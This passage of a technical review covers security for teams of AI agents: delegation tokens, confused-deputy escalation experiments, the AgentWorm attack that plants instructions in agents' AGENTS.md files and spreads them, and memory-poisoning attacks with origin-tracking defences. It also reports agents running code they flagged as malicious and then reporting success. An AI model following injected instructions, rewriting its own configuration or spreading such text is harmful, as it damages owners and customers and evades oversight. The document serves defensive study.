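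South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, had earlier proposed involving the user more directly. Their scheme has one token that identifies the user, one that identifies the agent, and a delegation token that refers to both. The user signs the delegation token, which can list limits and an expiry time. An infected mail reader could then misuse an authorisation the manager had signed, but couldn't create a new one.

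Token exchange also makes revocation harder, because it creates no lasting link between the two tokens. Cancelling the manager's original token doesn't automatically cancel the release agent's, though a short expiry time limits how long that token remains usable. For long jobs, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends interrupting agents already at work when permissions change, since a check at the start would miss later changes.

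### Tokens that any holder can narrow

*AIP* (2026) notes that only the authorisation server can narrow an OAuth token, so every handoff between agents needs a request to the server. Capability tokens avoid this because holders can add restrictions without contacting the issuer but cannot remove them.

Macaroons, which Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, do this with a chain of authentication codes. The function HMAC takes a key and a piece of text and produces a short code that nobody can feasibly work backwards from. Suppose the release agent holds a token to publish and starts a sub-agent to upload version 3.3. The issuer made the first code with its secret key *K*, and the release agent's harness adds two restrictions:

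*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, token identifier)
*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "version 3.3 only")
*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "before 15:00")

The sub-agent receives the identifier, the text of both restrictions and the last code, *s*₂. It can compute *s*₃ to add a third restriction. It would need *s*₁ to drop the time limit, and it can't recover *s*₁ from *s*₂. The publishing service has *K*, so it recomputes the chain, compares the last code with the one it received and checks that every restriction holds.

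Asor (2026) points out in *Agent Delegation Chain* that every service that verifies macaroons could also forge them, because checking a macaroon takes the same key as making one. Biscuit avoids this by using public-key signatures. *Vouchsafe* (2026) describes a Biscuit token as a sequence of signed blocks, with restrictions written in a small logic language, that services can check without calling the issuer. But those services have to run software that evaluates the language, and Asor's IETF draft favours formats that OAuth systems already use.

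Adding a restriction to a token creates a narrower copy and leaves the original valid. An infected release agent could therefore skip the restrictions and pass its full token to a sub-agent, which would then have all of the release agent's authority, but no more. The harness should add the restrictions at each handover without relying on the model, and the first token should grant as little authority as possible.

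*AGENTCAP* (2026) turns this into a set of conditions. A child token must keep the parent's action *a* and resource *r*, may not have a larger budget of calls *b* or a later expiry *e*, and must have a smaller remaining delegation depth *d*:

*a*′ = *a*,  *r*′ = *r*,  *b*′ ≤ *b*,  *e*′ ≤ *e*,  *d*′ < *d*

If the release agent's token has a depth of two, its sub-agent's token can have a depth of at most one, and a helper of that sub-agent must have a depth of zero, so the chain ends there. The budget condition *b*′ ≤ *b* applies to each child separately, so a parent with ten calls left could create five children with ten calls each. To keep the total at ten, the gateway that checks the tokens must also count the children's calls against the parent's budget.

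A depth limit restricts how far agents can pass on authority, but it doesn't restrict the text they send. A helper at depth zero can still send another agent a hostile instruction, even though it can't give that agent its permission to publish.

An issuer can also tie a token to the agent's key pair, as with the credentials in the previous section, so that a stolen copy can't be used without the private key. This method, called proof of possession, doesn't stop an infected agent from misusing its own token, because the harness still signs for that agent.

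### Tests of escalation between agents

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) showed how effectively an attacker can use a confused deputy when no such checks exist. They tested three frameworks for building teams of agents (AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT) with four models from 2024. A user asked the team to look at a web page or file with hostile content. The agent that read it couldn't run code, but it passed the content on as though it were a routine report on its own work. The attack succeeded if another agent then ran the attacker's program.

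Attacks using hostile web pages succeeded in 45% to 64% of runs, depending on the set-up, according to the paper's averages over the models. Averages calculated from its per-model figures are higher, from 49% to 77%. Each combination of set-up and model had 60 runs. Older injection methods, aimed at a single agent, succeeded in at most 1% of runs.

GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when a user asked for it directly, but the web-page attack succeeded in 58% to 90% of runs against teams of agents built on the same model. In some runs, one agent refused and another found a way to complete the task. In others, the coding agent noted that the program was malicious but reported success to the coordinating agent, which ordered it to run the program. A model's refusals are therefore a poor substitute for a permission check, even if newer models refuse more often.

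Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, reproduced the problem with a home assistant. An outside supplier's search agent with no access to the front door got the smart-lock agent to open it. Variants of the attack worked on two other multi-agent systems. The team's defence, SEAgent, stopped the front-door attack. It records which agents and tools have influenced one another during a job, and blocks any path from an unverified agent to a sensitive tool, however many trusted agents lie between them.

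That was a single case, because the team found no large benchmark for confused deputies. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for single agents, SEAgent reduced the attack success rate from 39% to zero. The protection depends on correct labels for every agent and tool. In a separate test of ordinary tasks, SEAgent wrongly blocked about 5% of those that needed three or more tools, because the labels marked Wikipedia as an unverified source. Ji and colleagues suggest marking it as trusted, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so this change would remove the false alarms but give attackers a way to send hostile text to the agents.

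In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) tested the tokens. They first ran LangGraph and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none of the three restricted by default what one agent could delegate to another. The specification for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, goes further by including short-lived tokens that work with only one server, but it doesn't reduce the authority they carry from one agent to the next.

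The two researchers then built a broker of about 160 lines of code that issues a narrower token at each hop and checks every tool call. It withstood 11 direct attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. They also simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could take all 8,100 actions with an ordinary shared credential, but an average of only 1.5 with the broker.

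The second figure reflects the simulation's setup more than conditions in real companies. The simulated sub-agents had tiny tasks, and the broker limited them to exactly those tasks. An engineer in a hurry might grant a real sub-agent several hundred actions. The simulated agents also followed scripts instead of using a live model, and both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. The more general finding is that a sub-agent's reach depends on its grant and no longer grows with the company's systems. This holds only if an attacker can't impersonate the agent. In one further test, an attacker with the victim's identity could use a stolen token.

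### Harm within the granted permissions

Dantuluri and Sundi define a confused deputy as an authorised agent that an attacker steers towards an unintended purpose. Their broker stops this only when the attacker's goal falls outside what the token permits.

Suppose the head of engineering wants the release agent to publish only the bug fix. A token can specify the product, version 3.3, a single use and a deadline. It can also include a cryptographic fingerprint of the exact file, so nobody can swap in another. But the fingerprint can't show that the file contains the bug fix and nothing else. A hostile note may have led the coding agent to add a few harmful lines the day before, using its ordinary permission to change code. The head of engineering then approves version 3.3, the release agent publishes that exact file, including the harmful lines, and every request passes the intersection check.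 In *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of agent teams, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn more generally that each exchange can be valid while the execution as a whole is unsafe.

The details of a permitted action can also be wrong. Ji and colleagues tested CaMeL, a defence that plans an agent's tool calls from the user's request before the agent reads any outside text. In one test, a homeowner asked the agent to give their daughter access to the front door and said that her ID was in a recent message. The agent followed the planned steps in order, but a hostile message supplied a different ID and the wrong person got access. The homeowner had authorised the agent to grant access, and a rule that allowed only the daughter's ID would have required someone to know that ID in advance.

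South and colleagues distinguish permissions for resources from permissions for tasks. Software can enforce "may read this folder" exactly, but "may prepare the quarterly report" is much harder to turn into a list of operations, and a model that interprets it may get it wrong or follow an injected instruction. They recommend enforcing strict limits on resources and using a model only to draft those limits from plain language for the user to review. This limits the damage an agent can do, but it can still cause harm within those limits.

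An infection can also usually spread without exceeding that ceiling. The mail reader has to write summaries and the coding agent has to read them, and the same permissions let a hostile note pass from one to the other. Narrow delegation limits what each infected agent can do, but it reduces the number of infected agents only where it removes a route between agents.

### What the restrictions cost

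These limits add little computing time. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker took about 2.6 millionths of a second to check a call and 5.4 millionths to exchange a token, while a model typically takes hundreds of milliseconds or more to respond. Running the identity system and keeping its rules correct is the larger burden.

The intersection rule reduces that work. A company with 30 agents has 870 ordered pairs in which one agent could ask another for something, and a separate policy for each pair would be unmanageable. With the intersection rule, the company needs one list of permissions for each agent and one for each kind of task. If it has 50 kinds of task, that makes 80 lists, plus the permissions its staff already have. But tasks change, and a list that lacks a needed permission blocks legitimate work. An engineer who has to fix such lists every week will be tempted to add more permissions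 than necessary.

Asking a person about unclear cases avoids some of this, but South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which users approve requests without reading them. Companies also make mistakes with much simpler controls. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers, more than 40% of which offered their tools without authentication. Each of the 119 OAuth servers tested in the survey had at least one authentication flaw.

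The standards are still changing too. The IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) counts several dozen competing drafts on agent identity and delegation, and the IETF's OAuth group only took up work on agents acting for users in June 2026. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes tokens that list the tools an agent may call and limit the arguments it may pass to them, but a company that adopts such a format now may have to replace it later.

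The three-agent company can start by using token exchange only for the few permissions that could do the most damage, such as publishing a release and changing the release script. If the rules for reading the release history are too loose, an attacker learns some version numbers, but loose rules for publishing put every customer at risk.

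## Separating agents' files and protecting their configuration

Narrow permissions don't remove the hostile note from the company's notes folder. How much more harm it does depends on how often a harness loads the file containing it. The harness might load a note about one customer's invoice once a month, but it loads an agent's standing instructions into context every time the agent starts.

OpenClaw, the framework behind the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, gives each agent a workspace, a folder of plain text files on its owner's computer. SOUL.md describes the agent's personality and values, and AGENTS.md holds its working rules, including what to do when a session begins. When a session starts, the harness copies both files into the system prompt, the part of the context reserved for standing instructions, without checking who last changed them. The agent can edit these files because its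 owner wants it to remember preferences and improve its routines.

Suppose a hostile email leads the mail-reading agent to add one line to its AGENTS.md. The harness discards the one context that contained the email, but it loads the added line into every later context, among the owner's rules, with nothing to show that it came from a stranger. If ten copies of the agent share the workspace and each starts five times a day, the line enters 50 contexts a day.

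### Where each agent can write

The company's three agents share a notes folder, so an infection can spread by six routes, one from each agent to each of the other two. The company could replace the shared folder with separate folders and two limited handover points.

| Folder | Mail-reading agent | Coding agent | Release agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own working notes | read and write | read and write | read and write |
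| Its own standing instructions | read | read | read |
| Other agents' notes and instructions | no access | no access | no access |
| Bug reports | write | read | no access |
| Finished builds | no access | write | read |

Two routes remain, from the mail reader to the coding agent and from the coding agent to the release agent. Neither leads back, so an instruction that travels only through files stops after two hops. In the formula for ρ in the first section, a one-way route makes *b*₁₂ or *b*₂₁ zero. If copies of the same agent don't share notes, *b*₁₁ and *b*₂₂ are also zero, and so is ρ. The infection can still do damage at each agent it reaches and travel by message.

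Agents rarely come with this separation. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found no deliberate isolation between tasks in the agents it examined, although operating systems have kept programs apart since the time-sharing era. Some newer multi-agent systems do better. In *WeaveMX* (2026), each worker agent keeps its scratch notes in its own folder and reads shared files only through paths the designer has declared. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes a stricter system for mathematical research, where a file reaches other agents only after automatic checks and approval by a coordinating agent. If a language model gives that approval, a hostile file might influence that model too.

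A shared scratch folder also undermines the checks that agents make on one another's work. In an experiment in *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026), a main agent read a shared file, found the word SAFE and recorded that the file had passed. Meanwhile, a second agent changed the file to COMPROMISED. The record still showed a pass, and neither agent learned what the other had done.

The standing instructions need write protection that the agent can't remove. In Docker's *Sandbox Mode*, the agent runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The agent can change files in its working folder but can only read its configuration folder. An engineer edits the configuration from outside the virtual machine.

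The lock has to apply to the files themselves, whichever tool an agent uses to change them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 77 of them, a rule covered the harness's own file tools but not the shell, through which an agent can run almost any program.

Folders that contain programs need the same protection. OpenClaw's plugins, called skills, can include scripts that run without the model reading them. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 followed hostile text in a skill's description in 3% of trials but ran hostile scripts every time. A read-only file also offers little protection if it links to a document that strangers can edit, as Ash's memory did in *Agents of Chaos*.

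Working notes can't be read-only, but the harness can limit how long they last. It can run each task in a new container, an isolated environment with its own files, and delete the container afterwards. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of risks in agents that work with files, uses a new container for every run and exports the permitted results before deleting the container. The company has to choose those exports carefully, because exporting the whole notes folder would also save any hostile notes in it.

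Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, recommends using a container, a virtual machine or the company's own sandbox software when the agent works unattended.

### The AgentWorm attack

Zhang, Wei and colleagues showed in *AgentWorm* (2026) that separate folders are not enough to protect agents that can rewrite their own standing instructions. They built a worm, first called ClawWorm, for OpenClaw agents on an isolated test network. The agents shared no files and could reach one another only through a simulated chat channel.

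An infected agent persuades a second agent to write the worm's instruction into its own AGENTS.md. When the second agent restarts, its harness loads the instruction and the agent carries out an action the attacker chose. The agent then passes the instruction on during ordinary conversation. A trial counted as a success only if the target stored the instruction, executed it after a restart and spread it.

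The instruction reached the agent through a web page, a skill from OpenClaw's public marketplace or the chat message itself. The instruction was to collect details about the agent's computer, waste the computer's resources or fetch further orders from an outside address. Fetching orders this way turns the infected agents into a botnet. The team tried each of the nine combinations of route and action 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials.

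The worm succeeded in 63% of trials. The rate ranged from 40% with Kimi K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax M2.5. The other models tested were DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5 and Nemotron 3 Super. Skills were the most effective route, at 82%, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. Each trial allowed up to three attempts, which made a large difference for some models. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate, for example, rose from 54% after one attempt to 78% after three.

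In 90 further trials, the team restarted infected agents five times. No agent had removed the instruction from AGENTS.md by the fifth restart, and on average agents executed it after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route of infection. The team also followed 90 chains of infection for up to five hops. The chains averaged 4.8 hops through skills but only 3.0 through direct messages, because the models reworded the instruction as they passed it on and it became vaguer.

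Some infected agents spread the instruction without executing it. Kimi K2.5 stored the instruction in 65% of trials and spread it in 55%, but executed it in only 48% because it often refused the stored command after a restart. An owner who looked only for suspicious commands would have missed some of these infections.

The worm would probably spread more slowly outside the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues note that real channels contain other traffic, that people may notice a strange request and that some owners change the default settings. The models they tested date from no later than early 2026, and none came from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Wang and colleagues tested those three companies' models on OpenClaw with prompts designed to plant hostile text in an agent's files. Even the most resistant, Claude Opus 4.6, changed the files that define its identity and rules in 65% of attempts.

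The attack transferred only partly to Hermes Agent, a framework that Nous Research developed independently. Hermes scans skills when a user installs them, and loads a skill's full text only when the agent needs it. The scanner blocked the original versions of the worm every time. The team then adapted the worm, which succeeded in 57% of 60 trials with MiniMax M2.5, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw with the same model. Hermes also blocks addresses on private networks, so the team left out the web-page route. The results don't show whether Hermes would resist a hostile page on the public internet.

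### Rules, restrictions and the sandbox

The team tested defences on four of the models, leaving out Nemotron. With no defence, the worm succeeded against these four in 65% of trials.

Written safety rules helped least. The rules came from guides and templates that OpenClaw users had published. General advice to be careful reduced the worm's success rate to 55%, and adding a rule to treat outside text as data reduced it to 53%. The strictest version also forbade agents to change their own files on instructions from messages, web pages or skills, but the worm still succeeded in 37% of trials, and in 50% when it arrived through a skill.

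When the strictest rules failed, the model had usually read the safety rule and the hostile instruction in the same file and given them equal authority. It then followed the one with more concrete steps. A later section discusses why warnings worked better in some other experiments.

OpenClaw also has two controls that don't depend on the model's judgement. An owner can restrict the shell commands an agent may run, or turn on a sandbox, which runs the agent's tools in a container. The table shows how often each phase succeeded.

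| Phase | No defence | Command restrictions | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stores the instruction | 79% | 75% | 0% |
| Agent executes it after a restart | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent spreads it | 76% | 70% | 0% |
| All three | 65% | 0% | 0% |

Command restrictions reduced the overall success rate to zero only because an attack had to complete all three phases to count as a success. Agents stored and spread the instruction almost as often as before, since they changed AGENTS.md with a separate file tool that the restrictions didn't cover. In a company with mixed settings, restricted agents could therefore pass the instruction to an agent that was free to run the command.

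Even the zero for execution may be too favourable. The paper first describes the order-fetching version of the worm as working without the shell, but counts it in the defence test among the versions that needed a blocked shell command. If this version does work without the shell, the restriction would not stop it.

The sandbox stopped all three phases in all 180 trials. The agents' changes to AGENTS.md stayed inside the container, so the harness did not load them at the next start.

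### What the zero means

Suppose a model accepts a hostile instruction with probability *q*, and a fraction *k* of its writes outlast the session. The instruction then survives with probability *qk*. The sandbox didn't make any model better at recognising hostile instructions, but it sets *k* to zero. The probability of survival is therefore zero whatever the value of *q*, and 180 trials are enough to confirm that the mechanism works.

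For the same reason, the sandbox also discards useful notes, such as a reminder the mail reader wrote that one customer's refunds need a manager's approval. Zhang and colleagues did not measure this loss, and they report no test of how well a sandboxed agent does its ordinary work.

Wang and colleagues found a similar drawback in a different defence. They instructed agents to be cautious about changing their own memory and identity files and to wait for the owner's approval. On average, hostile changes fell from 87% of attempts to 5%, but legitimate changes fell from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2%, depending on the model. The models rejected nearly all updates instead of telling good ones from bad. Because this defence was a written instruction, the figures don't measure the effect of a technical lock, which would block every update to the same files until someone opened it.

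The company can reduce the burden by treating standing instructions and working notes differently. Standing instructions rarely change, so an engineer can update them by hand. Working notes are more useful if some are kept, which requires the checks on long-term memory described in the next section.

Another option is to hold an agent's changes for review. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps these changes apart from the real files until a user accepts them. The agent can see its changes and keep working, but it can't accept them. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same as without YoloFS, and needed less input from the user. But a hurried reviewer might accept a hostile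 sentence in a notes file, because it is harder to spot than a deleted folder.

The zero result also depends on how an owner configures the sandbox. OpenClaw's documentation page *Workspace access* lists three settings. By default, sandboxed tools use a separate workspace and can't see the agent's real one. A second setting lets them read the real workspace, and a third lets them write to it. With write access, a hostile change would reach the real AGENTS.md, so the zero result would no longer be guaranteed.

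Zhang and colleagues describe a container whose contents vanish at the end of the session. But according to OpenClaw's documentation page *Sandboxing*, OpenClaw by default uses one container per agent, not per session. Files in the separate workspace may therefore last longer than the paper suggests, although they can't alter the real startup files. An owner who wants a clean start each time can choose one container per session and check that old files are gone.

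Discarding files also doesn't protect the current session. Zhang and colleagues tested for spread by sending each agent an ordinary message in a new channel, which shows whether an infection lasts. But an agent that has just read a hostile message still has it in its context and could repeat it to another agent before the session ends. Preventing this requires limits on messages.

### Settings that owners leave off

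OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default. To find out how many owners turn it on, Zhang and colleagues collected the OpenClaw configuration files that were publicly indexed on GitHub in April 2026. They found 104 files and could parse 82 after removing duplicates. None of the 82 enabled the sandbox, and only three restricted commands. Fifty-one required a login for the gateway, the program that passes messages to the agent. A login keeps strangers from calling the agent directly, but it doesn't help when hostile text arrives in a channel the agent already reads.

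People who publish their configuration may differ from those who keep it private, and some of the files were templates that nobody was running. Even if the 82 files were a random sample, finding none that used the sandbox would be consistent with up to about 4% of owners using it.

The search may also have missed owners who had turned the sandbox on, if the researchers checked only the setting the paper names, *tools.sandbox*. OpenClaw's documentation places the switch under *agents.defaults.sandbox* or in the settings of an individual agent. The documentation may describe a different version from the one they studied, but the survey is still better evidence that few owners restrict commands than that none use a sandbox.

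The team also examined 393 published SOUL.md templates, 45% of which contained some security advice, mostly about privacy. The paper is inconsistent about how many templates protect the agent's own configuration files from change, giving fewer than five in one passage and none in another.

Inconvenience explains part of this. Zhang and colleagues found a complaint from an owner who weakened the setting after spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands. Zhong and colleagues found that sandboxes often block legitimate work, such as building or testing a program, and linked 41 of their 290 reports to sandboxes that were too strict, too loose or both. When a command fails in the sandbox, Codex and Cursor, two widely used coding agents, offer to rerun it outside the sandbox. Users who see that offer many times a day may turn the sandbox off altogether.

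### Isolation as a property to check

An owner who has turned on these settings still needs to know whether they work. Cai and colleagues define memory isolation as a condition that software can test whenever one agent starts another. Write *m*(*a*) for the memory of the parent agent *a*, meaning everything it retains or can retrieve, and *m*(*b*) for the memory of its new sub-agent *b*. Whoever sets up the sub-agent chooses how much it may inherit:

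- **everything:** *m*(*b*) ⊆ *m*(*a*)
- **a selection:** *m*(*b*) ⊆ *σ*(*a*, *b*), where *σ*(*a*, *b*) is the part of *m*(*a*) that the parent has selected
- **nothing:** *m*(*b*) = ∅

The harness can list what it is about to load into the sub-agent's context and compare the list with the permitted set. Any extra item fails the test. The test makes most sense when the sub-agent starts, because even a sub-agent that inherits nothing will gather its own material once it begins work.

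OpenClaw failed this test. Cai and colleagues told a main agent to read out a certain file whenever a user wrote "popcorn", then had it start a sub-agent whose only job was to tell jokes about history. When someone wrote "popcorn" to the sub-agent, it read out the file, although nobody had given it that rule. The researchers reproduced their attacks with models from five other suppliers, but these demonstrations don't show how often the problem occurs.

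If every new agent receives a full copy of its parent's memory, one hostile item in the main agent reaches all its descendants. If the main agent starts two sub-agents and each of those starts two more, six other agents receive the item. Removing it from the main agent's memory afterwards leaves those six copies in place. Sub-agents also miss any new safety rule that their parent receives after they start.

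Cai and colleagues propose labelling each part of the parent's memory and copying only the parts that the sub-agent's role requires. The history joker would then never have received the rule about the file. They also propose a shared log of withdrawn items, which each agent would check before using anything it inherited. The scheme depends on accurate labelling, which the researchers leave to future work. Hermes and another framework, Agent Zero, already start sub-agents with a narrower set of instructions, although neither enforces this as a security rule.

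The condition has two gaps. An agent that may inherit everything passes the test even if everything includes a hostile instruction, so the company should allow full inheritance only where a task needs it. The condition also covers only parents and their sub-agents, while the three agents in the software company work side by side. They need a second test. Let *W*ᵢ be the set of places where agent *i* can write, *L*ⱼ the set of places from which agent *j*'s harness loads text, and *H* the handover folders that the company has approved. For any two different agents,

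*W*ᵢ ∩ *L*ⱼ ⊆ *H*

In the folder table above, *H* contains the bug reports and the finished builds. A script could compare the actual permissions with this rule every night and report any folder where someone has loosened them as a temporary exception. A separate rule should keep each agent's standing instructions out of *W*ᵢ, since AgentWorm spread between agents that shared no folders.

An agent's actual access can differ from its configured permissions, so the company should also try to break the isolation. Test material had leaked earlier in *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents with memory, so its developers planted a canary, a marker file the agent should never be able to read. They confirmed that the container blocked access to the file while still letting the agent work. If the container isn't available, the benchmark records a failure instead of running the agent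 unprotected, which is safer than offering to repeat a failed command outside the sandbox.

### Places outside the harness

These tests cover only the places the company has thought to list. Probably no company would have listed the German wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board. OpenAI acknowledged the incident in September 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

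*W*ᵢ must therefore include every website, calendar, ticket system and shared document that an agent can change. If another agent reads one of these places, that place works like a shared scratch folder, and deleting the agents' containers doesn't clear it.

Cutting off the network is the most reliable control. OpenClaw's Docker containers have no network connection by default. The agent can still use a model on a remote server because the gateway handles that connection from outside the container. *DreamBench-SWE* runs the whole agent inside the container, so it has to leave the network open for the agent to reach its model. Its developers claim isolation only for files. *AgentS4D* sends the mail, web and messaging traffic in its tasks through services that record each request, but its containers can also reach the wider internet.

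Agents that need the web can go through a proxy that permits only approved sites. A rule that lets agents read any site but write to none is harder to enforce, because even requesting a page sends some text to the site. A short list of approved sites avoids much of this problem but prevents open-ended research.

The three agents in the software company need different lists. The coding agent has to download software packages but has no reason to post on public sites. The release agent needs to write to the download server, and the other two agents' harnesses should never load text from that server. The mail reader needs only the inbox and the release history, and it can leave its replies as drafts for a person to send. If the mail reader could send replies itself, an outsider who infected it could use those replies to communicate with it.

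## Controlling what enters long-term memory

If the company deletes the mail-reading agent's notes every night, any hostile notes are gone by morning, but the agent also forgets that one customer still runs version 3.1. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, measured this kind of loss in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. They gave agents a fact in one session, such as an agreed refund, and a task that depended on it in a later session. Agents without memory failed every such task. On the simplest ones, memory raised the success rate to between 55% and 100%, depending on the memory system and the kind of work. On tasks that needed nothing from earlier sessions, agents without memory succeeded 83% to 100% of the time. The company can therefore wipe the release agent's memory with little effect on its work, because that agent follows the same routine each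 time, but wiping the mail reader's memory would do much more harm.

When a fact changed between sessions in the pilot study, memory stores that overwrite the old value succeeded on 75% to 100% of tasks, compared with 35% to 70% for stores that search past text for the closest match. But the most useful memory is not always the safest, because a store that always keeps the newest value will also replace a supplier's real bank account with a false one from a stranger's email.

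### Who shares a memory

Long-term memory here means notes that a harness keeps between sessions and loads when they seem relevant. The company can limit how far a bad note spreads by deciding which agents and tasks share memory.

| Memory kept for | What agents can reuse | What one hostile note can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Each task | Nothing after the task ends | The rest of that task |
| Each agent | That agent's earlier work | That agent's later sessions |
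| Each principal | Anything learned while working for that person | Every agent working for that person |
| The whole team | Anything any agent has learned | Every agent |

*Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (2026) reports that most real systems mix these arrangements, with agents keeping their own working notes and sharing selected items. Separating memory by user matters when one agent serves several people. Ji and colleagues' access-control system, SEAgent, keeps separate context, tool results and memory for each user. A poisoned note from the support manager's sessions then can't influence work for the head of engineering, although the agent may have to learn the same fact twice.

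Sharing memory saves the most repeated work but spreads mistakes and attacks further. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a comparison in which poison spread more readily through shared memories than through separate ones. *GateMem* (2026) tested memories shared by several people in 91 long scenarios and found a consistent tension between usefulness, access control and reliable deletion. Checking each item's origin can make sharing safer. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), this reduced poisoning between agents from more than 60% to 3%, though forged origins made the check less effective.

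Private memories don't isolate agents whose users exchange files. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated workplaces and households of 3 to 12 people, each with an assistant that had its own memory and couldn't message the others. One document contained a hostile instruction. As people passed documents around, the attacker's goal entered the memories of 38% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and 98% of those running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In simulations with 30 assistants and three such documents, it reached 60% to 100% of the assistants, in chains of up to eight hops.

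One document in these simulations kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and led to 22 of the 30 infections in its run. Wiping an assistant's memory would not have ended that outbreak, because the next shared document could infect the assistant again. The main version of the attack depends on an internet service that the attacker controls, so a strict list of permitted sites would block that version.

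### Memory poisoning

Memory poisoning means planting text in an agent's memory to influence a later session. AgentPoison, a 2024 attack, required direct write access to the memory store. It succeeded at least 80% of the time with less than 0.1% of the store poisoned, according to *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026). MINJA, a 2025 attack, only required the attacker to send the agent queries, and it succeeded 76.8% of the time.

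The strongest attacks of 2026 need only one document that the agent reads while working. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models save a false memory from such a document, recall it later and then act on it. When models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of false memories about a user's preferences or beliefs and 91.5% of those meant to change an agent's actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2% and 6.5% respectively.

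The models differed less once a false memory was in the store. If a later task concerned a related subject, the memory software retrieved the false memory at least 90% of the time. Sonnet 4.6 then acted on 60% of the retrieved memories about actions, the lowest rate, and the other models acted on up to 89%. Sonnet 4.6's main advantage was therefore that it saved false memories less often. This is a reason to apply the strongest check before a memory is saved.

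The memory software also affects how often a planted item influences later tasks. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) planted one item in each of five memory systems and followed it through later tasks. After the attack was refined for each system, the item influenced at least one later task in 30% to 71% of runs on a single kind of work. Ordinary use weakened the effect. In longer runs that began with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation, the item affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, although with one system, Memora, it still affected at least one task in 45% of runs.

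When agents acted on planted text, they also saved records of what they had done, which added more copies of the text to the memory store. In the refined attacks, 37% to 63% of later sessions that retrieved planted text retrieved at least one of these copies.

Filters that inspect wording miss many harmful memories. The filter in *Utility Under Attack* (2026) caught 83% of prompt injections and flagged only 1.5% of harmless text containing suspicious words. But it refused none of 360 false memories, because they made factual claims instead of giving instructions. A false bank account number looks just like a real one. The classifier in *Share-Borne AI Virus* did better against memories that contained instructions. It flagged every infected memory from the main attack, but also 4 of 24 harmless ones that resembled instructions.

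Such filters at least add little overhead. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, ran four memory defences on harmless conversations and found no detectable loss of accuracy. Together they added 4.5% to the amount of text the models processed. One of them, which judged memories as the agent retrieved them, withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions. A blind review of 50 sampled removals found that the content justified only 2.

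Written warnings against saving outside text worked well on some models but were not reliable. Pulipaka and colleagues tried to plant false memories about preferences and beliefs in Kimi K2.6. With the best-tuned warning, the model saved 6.2% of them, but it saved 64.6% after the researchers adapted the attack to the warning.

### Judging a memory by its origin

If the wording doesn't reveal a poisoned memory, the harness can consider where the memory came from. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) describes three ways an agent can lose track of a memory's source, and calls them all laundering. The agent may summarise a web page, so that the page's claim looks like the agent's own note. A trusted tool may repeat text that came from outside. Or several planted items may agree with one another and appear to confirm a claim.

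Louck's defence, TMA-NM, records an item's origin when the agent saves it, and anything derived from untrusted text stays untrusted even if the agent rewords it. To use an untrusted value in a payment, the agent needs either the user's approval or confirmation from two independent trusted sources, such as an internal registry and the bank. The user's approval covers only the exact tool, value and amount and works once, so nobody can change the account number after the user agrees. In tests on eight models, laundering attacks, which make untrusted text appear trusted, succeeded up to 68% of the time against other kinds of defence and never against TMA-NM.

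That zero depends on correct labels. If an attacker takes over a channel that the harness trusts, the harness will record the attacker's text as trusted. Marking everything derived from outside text also flags many harmless notes. *MemLineage* (Ouyang, 2026) describes a defense that is meant to avoid this by estimating how strongly each old memory influenced a new one. The defense blocked every attack in its own test environment, but its guarantee holds only while the estimated influence stays above a set threshold.

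TMA-NM leaves out memory shared between agents, so the company also needs rules for what happens when one agent's notes reach another.

### How RTW-A breaks the chain

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, designed a defence called RTW-A for agents that spread hostile text through files and messages. It targets a chain of three events:

*W*(*f*, *t*₁) → *R*(*f*, *t*₂) → *A*(*t*₃),  with *t*₁ < *t*₂ < *t*₃

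An attack through long-term memory has three steps. An agent writes tainted text to a file, a harness later loads the file into a context, and an agent working from that context takes a high-risk action, such as messaging another agent, running a shell command or writing to shared files. Blocking any one step stops the attack, and the step that RTW-A blocks depends on the kind of stored text.

It blocks writes to the files that hold standing instructions, as the read-only folders in the previous section do. Administrators update these files through a separate, signed process.

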